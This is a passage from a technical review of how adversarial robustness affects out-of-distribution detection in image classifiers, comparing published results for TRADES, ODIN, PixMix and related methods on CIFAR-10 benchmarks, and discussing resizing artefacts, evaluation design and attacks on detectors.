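| SVHN | 91.97 | 80.11 | −11.86 |
| Textures | 90.14 | 73.73 | −16.41 |
| Places365 | 89.46 | 78.08 | −11.38 |
| MNIST | 93.83 | 51.55 | −42.28 |

The two groups trained their networks differently, so the last column does not measure the effect of TRADES alone. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on a schedule taken from HAT and kept the weights that did best under attack, while the ordinary network follows OpenOOD's recipe. A third ResNet-18 gives a rough idea of how much the recipe matters. It comes from *CSI* (2020), which presents a detector that learns by comparing altered copies of images. With ordinary training and the MSP score, its AUROC was 88.6% on SVHN and 85.8% on CIFAR-100,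 compared with 91.46% and 87.19% for OpenOOD's network. The recipe could therefore explain differences of one to three points, but probably not gaps of 11 points or more.

Testing only on SVHN would have shown one of the smallest losses. The ordinary network does better on the four far-OOD sets (91.4% on average) than on the two near-OOD sets (88.2%), as expected, but the TRADES network does worse on the far sets (70.9%) than on the near ones (74.3%). This reversal is due to MNIST, without which the TRADES network's far-OOD average would be 77.3%.

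The MNIST result is barely better than guessing because, by the GEN score, the TRADES network was about as confident about handwritten digits as about photographs of animals and vehicles. One possible explanation is that robust networks are most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, as Seguin and colleagues observed. But the result depends on the detector. Song and colleagues found that adversarial training barely affected the Mahalanobis score on MNIST.

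### What the pixels give away

LSUN photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 × 32-pixel images, so researchers commonly use a cropped or resized version of LSUN. The cropped version takes a small square from each photograph, so it often shows only a fragment of a room or building. The resized version shrinks the whole photograph. Researchers have prepared cropped and resized versions of ImageNet in the same way.

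The widely used resized sets contain noise from a faulty resizing operation. *CSI* demonstrates the problem with a detector that has no neural network at all. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values, a quantity called the total variation, and checks how far the sum is from the average for CIFAR-10 training images:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad S(x) = -\left|\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \overline{\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{train}}\right|$$

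A row of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has a total variation of 0.02. If noise changes the values to 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, the total variation rises to 0.57, although the average brightness hardly changes. The score therefore measures how smooth an image is and contains no information about its content.

The table compares this smoothness score with three learned detectors from the same paper. The rotation detector learns, without class labels, to recognise how far an image is rotated. The CSI version used here also learns without class labels.

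| OOD images | Smoothness, AUROC (%) | MSP (%) | Rotation (%) | CSI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original resizing | 95.7 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 97.5 |
| LSUN, corrected resizing | 44.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet, original resizing | 90.5 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 97.6 |
| ImageNet, corrected resizing | 52.8 | 87.4 | 83.2 | 93.3 |
| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 79.0 | 89.2 |

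The smoothness score beats both MSP and the rotation detector on the original resized LSUN images, but does slightly worse than guessing on the corrected ones. An AUROC above 90% on the original set is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar scenes.

Some detectors benefit more than others from the faulty resizing. On LSUN, correcting it lowered the rotation detector's score by 11.5 points but MSP's by only 3.2. The corrected sets also contain newly selected photographs, so these differences may not be due to resizing alone.

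The artefacts could distort comparisons between ordinary and defended networks. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small pixel changes, and it might learn to ignore resizing noise as well. Its AUROC on resized LSUN would then fall partly because it no longer used that noise as a clue, which would make the defence look more harmful than it is. With MSP, this effect is unlikely to account for more than about three points, because the ordinary network's AUROC is no more than that much higher on the original images than on the corrected ones. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of network on both the original and corrected sets, which would show whether the effect is real.

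SVHN has a milder form of the same problem. Its house numbers differ enough in smoothness from CIFAR-10 photographs that the pixel score reaches 85.9%, higher than the TRADES network's 80.11% with GEN. CIFAR-100 is a cleaner test because smoothness barely distinguishes its images from CIFAR-10's. Its results also vary much less between training runs than SVHN's.

### A defence tested on LSUN

Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, tried to make one network robust in both respects: it should classify familiar images correctly and reject unfamiliar classes, even under attack. They start from adversarial training and make four additions:

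- layers inside the network that filter adversarial noise out of the features;
- a decoder that must rebuild the unmodified image from the features of the attacked one;
- an extra task, recognising how far the image has been rotated;
- a second network that sees only unmodified images, with a penalty when the two networks' predictions differ.

The decoder and the rotation task push the network to keep information that it does not need to tell the known classes apart but that may help to identify unfamiliar ones. At test time, a method called OpenMax moves some of the evidence for the known classes to an extra "unknown" class when the image's features are far from the class averages.

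With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, Shao and colleagues measured performance by the macro-averaged F1 score. A class's F1 score combines the share of its images that the network identifies correctly with the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct. The macro average gives every class, including "unknown", equal weight.

| Network | Images | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized | ImageNet, cropped | ImageNet, resized |
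|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unmodified | 82.1 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 76.2 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 7.3 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Adversarially trained | Attacked | 35.0 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| Full defence | Attacked | 66.7 | 58.7 | 65.9 | 58.1 |

The full defence clearly helps under this attack. But the table has no row for the defended network on unmodified images, so it does not show whether the defence improves or worsens ordinary detection on LSUN. With the ordinary network, F1 was 3.4 points lower on resized LSUN than on cropped LSUN, so OpenMax probably made little use of the resizing noise.

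The F1 scores cannot be compared with AUROC because they measure classification as well as detection. A network that labels more cats and dogs correctly gets a higher F1 even if it is no better at rejecting LSUN scenes. The attack makes this problem worse because it targets the predicted label, not the detection score. It takes five PGD steps of size 0.01, using the true label for CIFAR-10 images and the network's own prediction for unfamiliar ones. The ordinary network's drop in F1 from 78.7 to 3.8 on resized LSUN must therefore come largely from misclassified CIFAR-10 images.

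A separate experiment by Shao and colleagues avoids the mixture. They trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, treated the other four as unfamiliar and reported AUROC. Under the same kind of attack, the adversarially trained network reached 68.79% and the full defence 74.42%, with standard deviations of 3.23 and 2.05 points over three choices of classes. This gain of less than six points is much less impressive than the 24-point gain in F1 on resized LSUN. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes, the gain was even smaller, from 56.57% to 59.94%. The ordinary network reached only 59.50% on TinyImageNet without any attack.

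Lyons Keenan and colleagues later retrained this defence and tested it on unmodified images with GEN. Its AUROC was higher than that of TRADES on all six sets, by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100, 6.4 on SVHN and 16.6 on MNIST, but lower than that of OpenOOD's ordinary network on every set. The defence seems to recover some of the AUROC lost in adversarial training, but how much depends heavily on the dataset.

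### Training outliers that resemble the test

Outlier exposure trains a detector on some out-of-distribution images, so its results depend on how similar those are to the test images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues took their training outliers from TIN597, a dataset of the same kind as TinyImageNet, and made sure it shared no images with the TinyImageNet test set. Plain outlier exposure still reached an AUROC of 99.97% on TinyImageNet, but only 90.63% on CIFAR-100.

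TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 are about equally hard for OpenOOD's ordinary network, which scores 89.20% and 87.21% on them with GEN. Outlier exposure closes almost all of that network's gap to 100% on TinyImageNet, but only about a quarter of it on CIFAR-100.

Removing duplicate images does not prevent this kind of leakage. Training outliers and test images from the same source can share a photographic style, a range of subjects and traces of the same resizing software. A network that learned to recognise any of these would do well on TinyImageNet without having learned much about unfamiliar images in general. The LSUN artefacts make resizing traces a plausible clue, but the experiment does not show which clue the network used.

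A high score doesn't prove leakage either. The same network scored above 99% on SVHN and MNIST, and neither resembles TIN597. Those images may be far enough from CIFAR-10 that almost any outliers teach the network to reject them. The TinyImageNet score is suspicious because it contrasts with the score on CIFAR-100, which is also a set of small photographs of objects. The Places365 score, 93.18%, is also much closer to CIFAR-100's than to TinyImageNet's.

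TRADES uses no outliers, while many methods that aim at both robustness and detection do. Including TinyImageNet in the average gives those methods an advantage over TRADES that they might not have on images from an unknown source.

### Detectors that suit some networks

In Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the kind of OOD image accounted for about a third of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector accounted for about a fifth.

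The effect of the pairing of network and detector is more serious than that of the kind of image because it can change rankings. If near-OOD images lowered every AUROC by ten points, the kind of image would explain much of the variation, but the ranking of the networks would stay the same. This would be a problem only when comparing an average from one paper with an average over other datasets in another. A further 8.66% of the variation came from the network, the detector and the kind of image acting together, so the best pairing of network and detector can itself depend on the kind of OOD image.

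Near-OOD images partly hide the effect of the pairing of network and detector, because all the detectors struggle with them. When Krumpl and colleagues left these images out, the share explained by the pairing rose to 33.4%. A benchmark made up only of hard images could therefore make the choice of detector seem less important than it is.

Chen and colleagues' results show similar reversals on CIFAR-10. With the ordinary network, ODIN had the highest AUROC of all their detectors on MNIST, 95.24%, but on SVHN it reached 84.58%, almost seven points below plain MSP. SCALE, a detector that rescales a network's activations, had the best average rank across Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet networks, where MSP was among the weaker methods. On the CIFAR-10 network, however, SCALE averaged 85.11% over the six sets, while MSP averaged 89.83%.

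Robust training can also reverse the ranking of detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried several detectors on the network they had trained for both robustness and detection. Earlier papers had reported that two of these, relative Mahalanobis distance and simplified Hopfield energy, outperformed MSP on ordinary networks. On the robust network they averaged 83.23% and 85.79% on unmodified images, compared with 89.87% for MSP. Using a detector designed for ordinary networks to compare an ordinary network with a robust one may therefore overstate how much robust training harms detection.

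### Familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions

Croce and colleagues tested a separate question, whether defended networks still classify images correctly when the images change in other ways. They used three variants of CIFAR-10: CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set; CINIC-10, which takes the same classes from another source; and CIFAR-10-C, which adds common corruptions. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher clean and robust accuracy on all three. On CIFAR-10-C, robust networks, especially those trained under the ℓ2 norm, were often considerably more accurate than an ordinary network. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the relation between robust accuracy on the original and changed images, using 706 robust models and 23 kinds of change. But on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, robust accuracy fell by 18 points on average, and by 30 in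 fog. A TRADES network's clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 66.5%, and its robust accuracy from 52.6% to 31.6%.

The ranking on the original images is therefore a useful guide to the ranking on changed ones, with some exceptions, though none of the figures here measure out-of-distribution detection. One exception is HAT, which lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, against an average of 9. Li and colleagues observe that the most robust models lose the most points, which they interpret as diminishing returns. As a share of the starting value, however, the losses are similar. Their top-ranked model fell by 37%, from 70.7% to 44.4%, and TRADES fell by 40%.

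### What a joint test should report

A sound comparison needs several runs each of an ordinary and a defended network with the same architecture, training images and, as far as possible, training schedule. *Generative Cross-Entropy* reported a standard deviation of 3.2 points for SVHN. If that applies to both kinds of network, the difference between their averages over five runs each would still have a standard error of about two points, compared with about 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Many published differences on SVHN are too small to interpret without an estimate of this error.

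The OOD images should include CIFAR-100 or another near-OOD set that simple pixel statistics cannot separate from the ID images, along with several far-OOD sets. Reporting the smoothness score next to the learned detectors would take little effort and expose faulty resizing. If a method trains on outliers, at least some of the test sets should come from sources unrelated to those outliers. Results for each set matter more than the average, because one unusual set can dominate it. In the comparison of the ordinary and TRADES networks, including MNIST raises the average loss from 13.5 points to 18.3.

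At least one detector should use the output probabilities and at least one should use the features, with any settings tuned separately for each network. The full set of accuracy and detection measurements should be taken for both networks, with and without attack. Accuracy on corrupted or newly collected images of familiar classes is also useful, but should be reported in a separate column.

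## Does a robust classifier protect the detector from attack?

A robust classifier gives the detector only partial protection. With an ordinary classifier, an attacker can make almost any unfamiliar photograph pass as familiar. Adversarial training makes this harder, but if the attacker can alter both familiar and unfamiliar images, most adversarially trained networks tell them apart no better than guessing. The training keeps the network's output stable around familiar images but does not constrain it around unfamiliar ones. Some early evidence of protection also came from a weak attack, which fooled the detector less than unaltered images did.

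### Attacks that start from unfamiliar images

Most early work on adversarial examples altered images from the network's training classes. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) started from OOD images instead. Their attacker takes an image that shows none of the training classes, picks a target class such as "cat", and uses PGD to find a small change that makes the network classify it as "cat". They call the result an OOD adversarial example.

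An unmodified OOD image is of limited use to an attacker, who can't choose the label the network gives it and risks rejection because the network's confidence is often low. Perturbing the image solves both problems. ODIN treats high confidence as a sign that an image is in-distribution, so an attack that makes the network confident in "cat" also gets past ODIN without targeting its score. When the attack had a perturbation budget of 8/255, ODIN accepted 69% of the ImageNet photographs and 82% of the internet photographs. Doubling the budget raised both figures to at least 97%.

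Sehwag and colleagues then attacked an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. With CIFAR-10 images, the attack made the network predict a randomly chosen class 22.9% of the time. It succeeded 44.9% of the time with ImageNet photographs, 54.9% with VOC12 and 87.9% with Gaussian noise, but 5.1% with MNIST digits. The network was therefore more robust on familiar images than on most unfamiliar ones.

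The difference between CIFAR-10 and OOD images depends on which class the attacker targets. When the target was the class the network considered least likely, attacks succeeded on 5.1% of CIFAR-10 images and at most 12.2% of images from any OOD source. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep a CIFAR-10 image in its correct class, but a noise image has no correct class to keep, so an attacker may be able to move it to several classes easily. These rates measure how often the attacker reached the chosen class, not how many of the images a detector would have accepted.

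### An attack that did worse than no change

Song and colleagues attacked the classifier and detector together. Their attacker minimises

$$\lambda \, D(x) + \mathrm{CE}(f(x), T)$$

within a budget of 8/255, where $D(x)$ is the detector's measure of how unfamiliar the image is, $T$ is the chosen class and λ balances the two aims. With ordinary classifiers, between 82.5% and 100% of the attacked photographs passed, across six detectors and three sources of photographs.

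The table gives FPR95 in per cent for the ImageNet photographs. Deep-SVDD checks whether an image's features lie inside a sphere fitted around those of the training images.

| Detector | Ordinary classifier, unmodified | Ordinary classifier, attacked | Adversarially trained, unmodified | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 49.2 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2 | 97.1 | 58.6 | 57.3 |
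| Mahalanobis | 7.3 | 88.7 | 46.0 | 47.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1 | 100.0 | 68.6 | 65.6 |
| Autoencoder | 53.5 | 82.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6 | 99.5 | 58.6 | 96.7 |

Adversarial training protects ODIN less than the measured drop in attack success, from 100% to 49.2%, suggests. ODIN accepted 72.8% of the same photographs unaltered, and the attack budget allows an image to be left unchanged, so a competent attacker can always succeed at least 72.8% of the time. For both ODIN and outlier exposure, measured attack success is lower than the acceptance rate for unaltered images on all six sets of OOD images.

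The likely cause is the attacker's second aim, getting a chosen label. Suppose the robust network is 80% confident that an unfamiliar photograph shows a truck, and the attacker wants "cat". The attacker has to lower the truck's probability and raise the cat's above it. Against a robust network, the permitted change to the image may be too small to do this fully. The probability is then split between two classes, and the detector rejects an image it would have accepted unaltered. Only 20.0% of the ImageNet photographs both passed ODIN and received the chosen label.

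The autoencoder row supports this explanation. That detector does not use the classifier, so a perturbation that fools the detector should work with either classifier. Yet when Song and colleagues replaced the ordinary classifier with the robust one, the attacker's success rate fell from 82.5% to 53.5%, exactly the rate for unmodified photographs. The detector was no stronger, so the attacker must have used the perturbation budget on the classifier's label.

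For ODIN on these photographs, we can claim only that adversarial training lowered the worst-case FPR95 from 100% to somewhere between 72.8% and 100%. An attacker who ignored the label would probably raise the FPR95 above 72.8%.

### Why robustness around familiar images is not enough

Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a plane. Two squares contain the familiar classes, and two others contain outliers, which the network should treat as uncertain. An attacker can move any point by up to 1.5 in each direction. They trained a small network in four ways, all with outlier exposure, and set the detector to accept any point with confidence above 90%.

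For example, along the horizontal line at height 4.25, one group of outliers occupies positions −7 to −4 and one familiar class occupies 0 to 3. The detector must switch from rejecting to accepting somewhere between −4 and 0, and the training determines where that boundary can lie.

| Points attacked in training | Boundary positions that fit the training | Protection found |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 to 0 | Neither group |
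| Familiar points | −4 to −1.5 | Familiar points only |
| Outliers | −2.5 to 0 | Outliers only |
| Both | −2.5 to −1.5 | Both groups |

If training attacks only familiar points, the network must stay confident as far as −1.5, because an attacker can move a point there from 0. It must be uncertain at −4, where the outliers begin, but training does not constrain it in between. If the boundary is midway, at −2.75, an attacker can move an outlier from −4 to −2.5 and the detector will accept it. Attacking the outliers during training as well would have ruled out that boundary. Ordinary adversarial training constrains the network even less, because it includes no outliers.

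The results on real images only partly fit this picture. The table compares the AUROC on SVHN of the outlier-exposure and TRADES networks discussed earlier with that of ATOM, which adds a class for outliers and attacks some of them during training.

| Method | Images attacked in training | No attack (%) | ID→OOD (%) | OOD→ID (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | 99.68 | 4.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
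| ATOM | Outliers | 98.89 | 25.69 | 51.34 | 0.03 |
| TRADES | Familiar images | 80.11 | 64.72 | 67.30 | 51.83 |

ATOM partly resists attacks on OOD images but not attacks on ID images, as expected from the example on the plane. TRADES does better than the example would lead us to expect. Although it was trained without outliers, it resists the OOD→ID attack better than ATOM does. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs share edges, colours and textures, so a network trained to ignore small changes to one probably ignores some changes to the other. The squares in the example have no such shared features.

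Even so, an AUROC of 51.83% is hardly better than guessing, and TRADES does best on SVHN. When both kinds of image were attacked, its AUROC was below 50% on the other five OOD sets, from 49.23% on Places365 down to 33.55% on MNIST.

Training on attacked outliers can extend the protection to unfamiliar images. Sehwag and colleagues added 5,000 ImageNet photographs as a "background" class and attacked them along with the CIFAR-10 images during training. The attacker's success rate in getting ImageNet photographs classified as a chosen CIFAR-10 class fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. The test photographs came from the same source as the background training images, which favours the defence.

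*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) makes a more optimistic case for adversarial training alone. They measure the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce by altering an image within the budget. Their theoretical analysis and tests of RobustBench models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet indicate that adversarial training narrows this range. That could explain why TRADES keeps some of its detection ability under attack.

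Limiting how far an attacker can shift a score protects the detector only if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images stay far enough apart. Suppose an ordinary network gives a familiar image a score of 0.95 and an unfamiliar one 0.55, and an attacker can shift either score by 0.45. A robust network might give them 0.60 and 0.50 and limit the shift to 0.15. The attacker can now shift a score only a third as far, but this is still more than the 0.10 gap, so altering one image can reverse the order of the two scores.

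### How AUROC falls below chance

An attacker can push AUROC below 50%, the level of random guessing, by making most OOD images score higher than most ID images.

Attacks can easily fool detectors that use ordinary classifiers. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked MSP on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. MSP's average AUROC was 3.76% when they raised the scores of OOD images and 27.89% when they lowered those of ID images. To defend against such attacks, they smooth the score at test time by taking its median over noisy copies of the image.

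Reversing the detector's rule, so that high confidence marks an image as unfamiliar, would not help. The detector would be wrong about most unmodified images, and an attacker who knew the rule would push the scores the other way.

Attacking both ID and OOD images is harder to withstand because it in effect doubles the budget. In the TRADES results on SVHN, AUROC fell by 15.4 points when the attack targeted only ID images, by 12.8 when it targeted only OOD images, and by 28.3 when it targeted both, almost exactly the sum of the separate drops.

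The two-sided figure is a worst case, and many attackers would have no use for attacking in both directions. In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' driving example, an ID→OOD attack makes a clear road look abnormal, so the car slows down or changes route for no reason. An OOD→ID attack makes dense fog look like normal conditions, so the car fails to slow down. They regard an attacker who does both as more speculative. For someone worried only about hidden fog, the OOD→ID figure is the relevant one.

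### Published defences under a stronger test

By 2022 researchers had claimed that several defences protected detection as well as classification. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that the tests behind these claims had been too easy. Some tests allowed changes of only 1/255, some did not alter the ID images, and some attacked the predicted label instead of the detection score.

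They used the defence that Shao and colleagues tested on LSUN to show how much the attack's target matters. They attacked the CIFAR-10 images in two ways and measured accuracy and detection each time.

| Measurement | Attack on the label | Attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 41.9 | 77.7 |
| Detection AUROC (%) | 81.3 | 54.4 |

An evaluator who used only the label attack would report an AUROC of 81.3% and miss the fall to near chance under the detection attack. Using only the detection attack could instead overstate the classifier's robustness, since accuracy is far higher under that attack than under the label attack.

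Azizmalayeri and colleagues then attacked the detection scores of several networks directly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The next table gives AUROC for MSP with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, averaged over eight OOD sets. ALOE is adversarial training that attacks both the ID images and a set of training outliers.

| Training | No attack (%) | ID attacked (%) | OOD attacked (%) | Both attacked (%) |
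|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vision transformer | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| HAT | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| Shao and colleagues' defence | 69.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 15.4 |
| Adversarial training with unattacked outliers | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all the earlier defences do worse than chance. When both sides are attacked, all of them do, and the best result on CIFAR-10 is 41.5%, from HAT with OpenMax as the detector. The conclusion is too harsh for one-sided attacks, where HAT and ALOE stay somewhat above 50%. However, the attacks on these defences used only ten PGD steps, so a stronger attack might lower the figures further. Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose their own defence, ATD, which trains a separate detector on a robust network's features.

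The last two rows don't fully fit the lesson from the points on the plane. Attacking the training outliers should help most against OOD→ID attacks, but it raised AUROC there only from 52.7% to 53.8%. On the plane, the test outliers came from the same squares as the training outliers, whereas here they included birds, flowers and handwritten digits. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE works only when its training outliers closely resemble the OOD images it is later given.

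The absolute figures do not transfer between papers, because the training methods, detection scores and OOD images all differ. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' TRADES network averaged 46% over six OOD sets when both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked, against 17.4% for adversarial training here, although their attack ran for 40 steps. Both papers find that even when the classifier's labels are robust, the detector performs at or below chance if an attacker can alter every image.

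### Should a detector reject an attacked familiar image?

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, point out that "robust" has two meanings in this field. It can mean that the detector notices when an attacker has altered an image to change the classifier's label, or that the detector withstands attacks on itself. They tested the first by altering familiar images in this way and checking whether 16 post-hoc detectors flagged them.

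Most of the detectors did badly. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 attacked with PGD at 4/255, MSP had an AUROC of 4.08%, because the network usually assigned higher confidence to the attacked images than to the originals. The Mahalanobis score reached 99.95% against PGD but only 49.18% against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' test, the same 99.95% would count as a failure. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the detector should accept it. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* also argues that detectors should accept such images, because rejecting them causes needless alarms. Under the formal definition that Lorenz and colleagues adopt, a change that preserves an image's meaning doesn't alter whether it is ID or OOD. This definition is hard to reconcile with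 a test that rewards rejection.

They add to the definition the condition that the attack must change the classifier's attention map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the decision. Their own measurements suggest that such a change is an unreliable sign of an attack. DeepFool changed the label of every image they tested, but many of the maps remained very similar.

Whether the detector should reject attacked familiar images depends partly on the classifier. PGD changed the predicted labels of 99.88% of the images that Lorenz and colleagues attacked on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so rejecting those images would prevent many errors. Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified 45.8% of attacked images correctly under twenty PGD steps, so rejecting every attacked image would also discard many correct answers. A fair test of a robust classifier would therefore report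 how often the detector accepts attacked familiar images that are labelled correctly and, separately, how often it accepts those labelled incorrectly. Attacked OOD images need no such division, because every label the classifier could give them is wrong.

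## Which kinds of robustness help detection?

Training a classifier to cope with noise, blur and fog sometimes improves detection too, without the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. The benefit depends on how the training images are altered, on the dataset and on the detector. There is less evidence that robustness to adversarial attacks helps. The most direct claim that it does is in the paper on PRO, a detector that perturbs each image before scoring it. The paper describes the network behind PRO's best result as adversarially trained, but the network's developers appear to have trained it on augmented images, not adversarial ones.

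### Training for noise, blur and fog

Data augmentation alters training images to make them more varied. AugMix applies random sequences of edits to an image and blends the results with the original. It excludes edits that overlap with the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C to keep the test fair. Mixup takes a weighted average of two images and of their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog is labelled in the same proportions. RegMixup adds the Mixup loss to the ordinary loss on unmixed images.

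PixMix, which Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, proposed, mixes in pictures that belong to no class. The collection holds 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons. Each training image goes through four steps:

1. With a probability of one half, apply a random edit such as a rotation.
2. Choose a random number of mixing rounds, up to four.
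3. In each round, add or multiply in either a freshly edited copy of the original or a picture from the collection.
4. Train the network to give the result its original label.

The table compares PixMix with ordinary training, outlier exposure and five other augmentation methods. Cutout hides part of the image, CutMix replaces part of it with a piece of another image and mixes the labels, and AutoAugment searches for the edits that give the best validation accuracy. The attack uses 20 PGD steps and limits the perturbation to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

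| Training | CIFAR-10: corruption error (%) | CIFAR-10: error under attack (%) | CIFAR-10: detection AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100: corruption error (%) | CIFAR-100: detection AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| Cutout | 25.9 | 96.0 | 91.4 | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| CutMix | 26.5 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 51.5 | 74.4 |
| Mixup | 21.0 | 93.3 | 88.2 | 48.0 | 71.7 |
| AutoAugment | 22.2 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 47.0 | 80.4 |
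| AugMix | 12.4 | 86.8 | 89.2 | 35.4 | 84.9 |
| PixMix | 9.5 | 82.1 | 97.0 | 30.5 | 89.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 25.1 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 51.5 | 90.3 |

PixMix improves every column, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that it also raises clean accuracy. But other methods can improve corruption robustness or detection without improving the other. Outlier exposure gives the best detection and hardly changes the corruption error. AugMix more than halves the corruption error on CIFAR-10 but lowers AUROC there by 2.7 points. On CIFAR-100, it raises AUROC by 7.2 points. If we leave out outlier exposure, the rank correlation between corruption robustness and detection is zero on CIFAR-10 and about 0.8 on CIFAR-100.

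None of these methods is an adversarial defence. Even the PixMix network misclassifies 82.1% of CIFAR-10 images under a weak attack, and on ImageNet the same attack reduces the accuracy of every method tested to zero.

PixMix's advantage in detection almost disappears on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues tested several augmented ImageNet networks, with the following AUROCs for MSP and GradNorm, the gradient-based detector:

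| Training | MSP, near-OOD (%) | MSP, far-OOD (%) | GradNorm, far-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02 | 85.23 | 90.25 |
| PixMix | 76.86 | 85.63 | 72.27 |
| AugMix | 77.49 | 86.67 | 85.01 |
| RegMixup | 77.04 | 86.31 | 85.75 |

All three methods improve detection with MSP, by between 0.4 and 1.5 points, but worsen it with GradNorm, where PixMix lowers the score by 18 points. A user who switched to PixMix for its robustness and kept GradNorm as the detector would lose far more than they could have gained with MSP.

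Krumpl and colleagues found that the effect on detection also varies by detector in networks more accurate than their baseline. In these networks, aggressive training recipes such as Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 make familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detection declines sharply for SCALE and ReAct, hardly at all for GEN and GRAM, and not at all for KLM, which compares the output probabilities with a typical pattern for each class. The researchers suggest that detectors such as SCALE and ReAct are too closely fitted to ordinary networks. ReAct's cap, for instance, depends on which activations are unusually large, and a new training recipe can change that.

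Mixing the labels may be part of the problem. Mixup trains a network to split its prediction between the labels of the blended images, whereas PixMix trains it to keep the original label however much the image is altered. RegMixup, which also trains on unmixed images, doesn't harm detection with MSP. But label mixing can't be the whole explanation, because CutMix mixes labels without harming detection on CIFAR-10, and AugMix keeps the original labels yet does slightly worse than ordinary training.

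### Perturbing the image before scoring it

Some detectors use an image's response to small changes as evidence of whether it is familiar. ODIN, one of the detectors that Song and colleagues tested, starts from MSP with the logits divided by a temperature $T$. Writing this score as $S(x;T)$, it shifts the image once, in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

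The detector then uses $S(\tilde{x};T)$ as its score. The method relies on the shift raising the model's confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Krumpl and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and shifts of 0.0014 and 0.0028.

Chen and colleagues found that ODIN had a lower mean AUROC than plain MSP on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 86.26% against 89.83%. They attribute this to near-OOD images gaining false confidence while familiar images are already near the maximum. An image at 0.99 can gain at most 0.01, while one at 0.80 can gain up to 0.20. This explanation works best at low temperatures. At a temperature of 1,000, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give a top probability of only 0.334, so confidence still has plenty of room to rise.

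PRO, short for Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection, moves the image the other way. It looks for the lowest score near the image:

$$g^{*}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g(x+\delta)$$

Here $g$ can be MSP, GEN or another score based on the output probabilities. The search is a version of PGD:

1. Record the score of the unmodified image.
2. Compute the gradient of the score and move every pixel value by a small step in the direction that lowers it.
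3. Record the new score, and repeat for a set number of steps.
4. Use the lowest recorded score.

Suppose MSP gives a familiar and an unfamiliar image the same score, 0.90. Over three steps, the familiar image scores 0.89, 0.88 and 0.88, and the unfamiliar one scores 0.84, 0.71 and 0.75. PRO uses the minimum for each image, 0.88 and 0.71, which separates them. Taking the minimum matters because a step can overshoot. Chen and colleagues observed that a large step often raised the score of an unfamiliar image even though the gradient pointed downwards.

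PRO therefore applies a weak ID→OOD attack to every image. For GEN on CIFAR-10, the example settings are five steps of 0.001 each. The algorithm has no projection to limit the total change, so it can reach 0.005, not 0.001 as the formula suggests. These values apply after normalisation, which on CIFAR-10 usually divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.25. On the original 0–255 pixel scale, the maximum change is then about a third of a level, roughly 25 times smaller than the usual attack budget.

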